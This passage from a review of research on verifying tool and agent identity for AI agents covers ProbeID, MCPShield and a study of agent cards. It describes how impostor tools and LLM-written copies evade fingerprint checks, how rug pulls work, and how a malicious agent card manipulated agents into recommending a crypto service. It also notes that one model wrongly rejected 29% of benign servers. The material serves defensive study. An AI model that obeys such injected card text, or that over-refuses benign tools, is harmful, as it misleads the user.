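*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) proposes identifying a tool by how it answers test calls. When the operator admits a trusted tool, software uses the schema to generate up to 512 valid inputs, such as the smallest and largest permitted values, and stores the tool's answers. It ignores details that change anyway, such as timestamps.

Later, when several tools might be the trusted one, the software secretly draws m of the stored inputs and sends them to every candidate. It then calculates each candidate's average distance from the stored answers,

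D = (1/m) Σᵢ d(aᵢ, rᵢ),

where aᵢ is the candidate's answer to test i, rᵢ is the stored answer, and d runs from 0 for a match to 1 for a complete mismatch. The software picks the candidate with the smallest D, with two exceptions. It abstains if even the smallest D is too large, since then nothing matches, and if the runner-up is almost as close, since then the choice is ambiguous. The agent can then ask the user.

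The generated inputs contain none of the user's data, but the test calls still run the tool, so Chen and colleagues restrict them to calls that only read information or that run in a sealed-off environment. A tool that transfers money would need a safe test version.

The main benchmark mixed each genuine tool with eight impostors that had the same description but gave altered answers. When the software had to choose after at most 12 tests, it picked the genuine tool in 95.6 per cent of 450 cases, while programs that chose by description did little better than chance. With cautious thresholds, it made no mistakes but reached a decision within 12 tests in only 15 per cent of cases.

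Chen and colleagues had altered those answers mechanically. For a harder test, they used a language model to write working copies of 50 tools. In one version, they gave the model only the tool's listing and a sample answer. In the other, they also told it how the check worked, and it wrote the copies to evade that check.

| Model that wrote the copies | Copies | Genuine tool identified (%) | Abstained (%) | Copy accepted (%) |
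|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the check | 1 | 86 | 14 | 0 |
| Unaware of the check | 8 | 84 | 16 | 0 |
| Knew how the check works | 1 | 42 | 58 | 0 |
| Knew how the check works | 8 | 10 | 90 | 0 |

The column of zeros is less impressive than it looks. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the genuine tool was always among the candidates and matched its own stored answers exactly, so no copy could come closer. The informed copies did make the check abstain nine times out of ten, so an attacker who cannot get a copy chosen can still force the agent to ask the user.

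The check is harder when an impostor has replaced the genuine tool, because the original is no longer there to score higher. Chen and colleagues tested this with ten replaced tools. For eight of them, the simplest comparison accepted the replacement 15 per cent of the time with 8 tests, 0.6 per cent with 32 and never with 64. The other two passed however many tests the software used, because none of the stored inputs triggered their changed behaviour. In a trial with a working agent, replaced tools gave it wrong data in 15 of 16 tasks without the check and in 9 with it. The benchmark scored every task as a success in both cases, so an ordinary test of the agent would have missed the wrong data.

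An impostor can also behave properly most of the time. If it answers correctly for a share ρ of inputs, it passes m secret tests with a probability of at least ρᵐ. With ρ at 99 per cent, that minimum is about 53 per cent for 64 tests and 0.6 per cent for 512. An impostor that always answers correctly but keeps a copy of the user's data passes every test. It could do this with little effort by forwarding each call to the genuine tool and returning the reply, so the method protects users from wrong answers much better than from data theft.

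Legitimate tools can also change their answers. Chen and colleagues repeated the same calls to 59 tools on 16 real servers for eleven weeks, and 7 tools gave different answers even though their version numbers stayed the same. Three of these were weather tools with updated content, and none of the seven showed signs of malice. An operator would have to record new reference answers for such tools or accept false alarms.

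### Watching what a server does

*MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) also uses test calls, but it compares a tool with its own description, so it doesn't need stored answers. Before the agent first uses a server, the agent's model invents some calls and judges whether the replies fit the server's listing. If too many do not, the agent rejects the server. Otherwise the server runs in a confined environment that blocks access to files and network addresses outside an approved set. The model periodically compares the server's recent behaviour with its earlier behaviour and can withdraw trust.

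In tests of six models against 76 malicious servers, the average share of attacks stopped rose from 10 to 95 per cent. The later stages helped most against rug pulls. Test calls caught between 2 and 55 per cent of these attacks, depending on the model, and most of the others were detected while the server was running or in a later review.

The models differed more in how they treated benign servers. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B each stopped about 98 per cent of attacks, averaged over the six sets. Gemini wrongly rejected 3 per cent of benign servers and Qwen 29 per cent, which gives a d′ of about 3.9 for Gemini and 2.6 for Qwen. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the protection does not rely on over-refusal, but that is hard to accept for Qwen, given how many benign servers it rejected. The percentages imply a sample of only about 17 benign servers, so the exact rates are uncertain.

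MCPShield does not establish who runs a server, so the model has no reason to object to an impostor that does what its copied description promises. The confined environment also works only for servers on the user's own machine, because the client can't observe what a company running a remote server does with the data it receives.

### Agents that describe themselves

When an agent delegates work to another agent, the other agent's description of itself takes the place of a tool listing. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google released in April 2025, this description is a file called an agent card, which an organisation publishes at a fixed location on its web domain. The card gives the agent's name, provider, skills and address. Much of it is free text, which the delegating agent's model reads before deciding whether to hand over the task. A provider may sign its card but does not have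 to.

Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, searched 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid cards. Two human reviewers classed 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. A cryptocurrency service used the malicious card to tell agents that it "should be the top recommendation", so even this was manipulation rather than impersonation.

The researchers then had nine models judge three sets of cards: 260 invented adversarial cards, 600 made by inserting an attack into real cards (with the 60 originals for comparison), and the 310 from the web. The table gives percentages.

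| Model | Invented adversarial cards caught | Altered real cards caught | Their originals flagged | Benign web cards flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 97.0 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 86.5 | 92.3 | 6.7 | 28.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.9 | 88.0 | 15.0 | 45.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.5 | 91.0 | 5.0 | 25.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.8 | 86.3 | 15.0 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.8 | 68.8 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
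| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5 | 64.2 | 26.7 | 44.0 |
| Phi-4 14B | 42.7 | 56.8 | 26.7 | 46.5 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 25.8 | 33.7 | 5.0 | 14.9 |

The range from 25.8 to 92.3 per cent comes from the invented set, which contained no honest cards. Haiku ranked third there but flagged nearly half of the benign cards from the web. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ranked sixth but flagged only 2 of the 282 benign cards and caught 23 of the 28 untrusted ones. With so few untrusted cards, it is unclear whether Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite or GPT-5.5 was better at telling the two kinds apart.

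Even the false alarm rates are uncertain. The 60 originals were a random sample of the benign web cards, but Opus flagged 5 per cent of the sample and 26 per cent of the whole set. Chance is very unlikely to explain that gap, so the low rates on the originals may be underestimates.

These judgements are one part of SecCard, a proposed checking system. It first confirms that a card has the required fields. Fixed rules then add up points for warning signs such as lookalike letters, suspicious addresses and superlatives. Next, a language model with no tools or memory judges the meaning. The rules are better suited to disguised letters, because they convert these to ordinary ones and aren't affected by instructions hidden in the text. GPT-5.4 mini caught only 53 per cent of the invented cards that used such tricks. A model is better suited to misleading claims about skills, which may contain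 no suspicious words. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues don't prescribe how to combine the results, and the rates in the table are for the models alone.

None of these checks proves who published a card. If an impostor copied an honest agent's card and changed only the address, its claims would still look reasonable. A signature could expose the copy if the client knows whose signature to expect. However, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues stress that a correctly signed card can still contain lies.

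### What a verified name leaves open

Verifying identity does not protect against a dishonest provider, a rug pull or a hijacked account, because the identity is genuine in all three cases. A fingerprint would reveal a change to the listing, but not a change in behaviour if the listing stays the same.

An honest new company may have no signature, no history and no stored answers from when it was trusted. If a fifth of honest providers had not yet signed their listings, an agent that refused every unsigned tool would have a false alarm rate of 20 per cent, however sound the cryptography. Until signing is nearly universal, a missing signature is a reason to look further or ask, while a signature that fails verification is a reason to refuse.

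The checks also differ greatly in the time and computation they need. Cartograph verified each signature in under a millisecond, while the models took 1 to 17 seconds to judge an agent card. MCPShield's test calls used roughly 10 to 100 times as many tokens as ordinary use of the server. A full ProbeID check can require 512 calls to each candidate, which takes minutes with a slow remote tool. If such a check cost $1 and always worked, running it before a $500 payment would be worth the money only if the chance of an impostor was above 0.2 per cent. Signature checks are fast enough to run every time, but extensive testing makes more sense when the operator first admits a tool, after an unexplained change, or before an expensive and irreversible action.

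An identity check cannot establish which provider the user meant. If a user asks for "the weather tool" and two verified companies offer one, both signatures are valid. The client should record the provider's identifier when the user first connects the tool, then use it for later requests. If the client has no record, the agent can ask the user which provider they meant, listing the verified names.

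### Who should do which part?

Software should handle any check that has an exact answer, such as whether a signature is valid, whether the connection goes to the address in the signed listing, and whether the schema has changed since the user approved it. Software makes the same comparison every time, and persuasive text has no effect on it. These checks should run before the model sees the options, and the model should not be able to overrule a failed check.

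The model is needed where there is no exact answer. It has to work out whom the user wants to deal with, notice when a request doesn't fit the relationship, and decide when a question is worth interrupting the user. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier's latest invoice. The model identifies the supplier, and software confirms that the invoice came through that supplier's verified account. If a thief has taken over the account and sent an invoice with new bank details, the invoice's signature will still be valid. The model then has to notice that the change is unusual and check it with the supplier through a contact the user already had.
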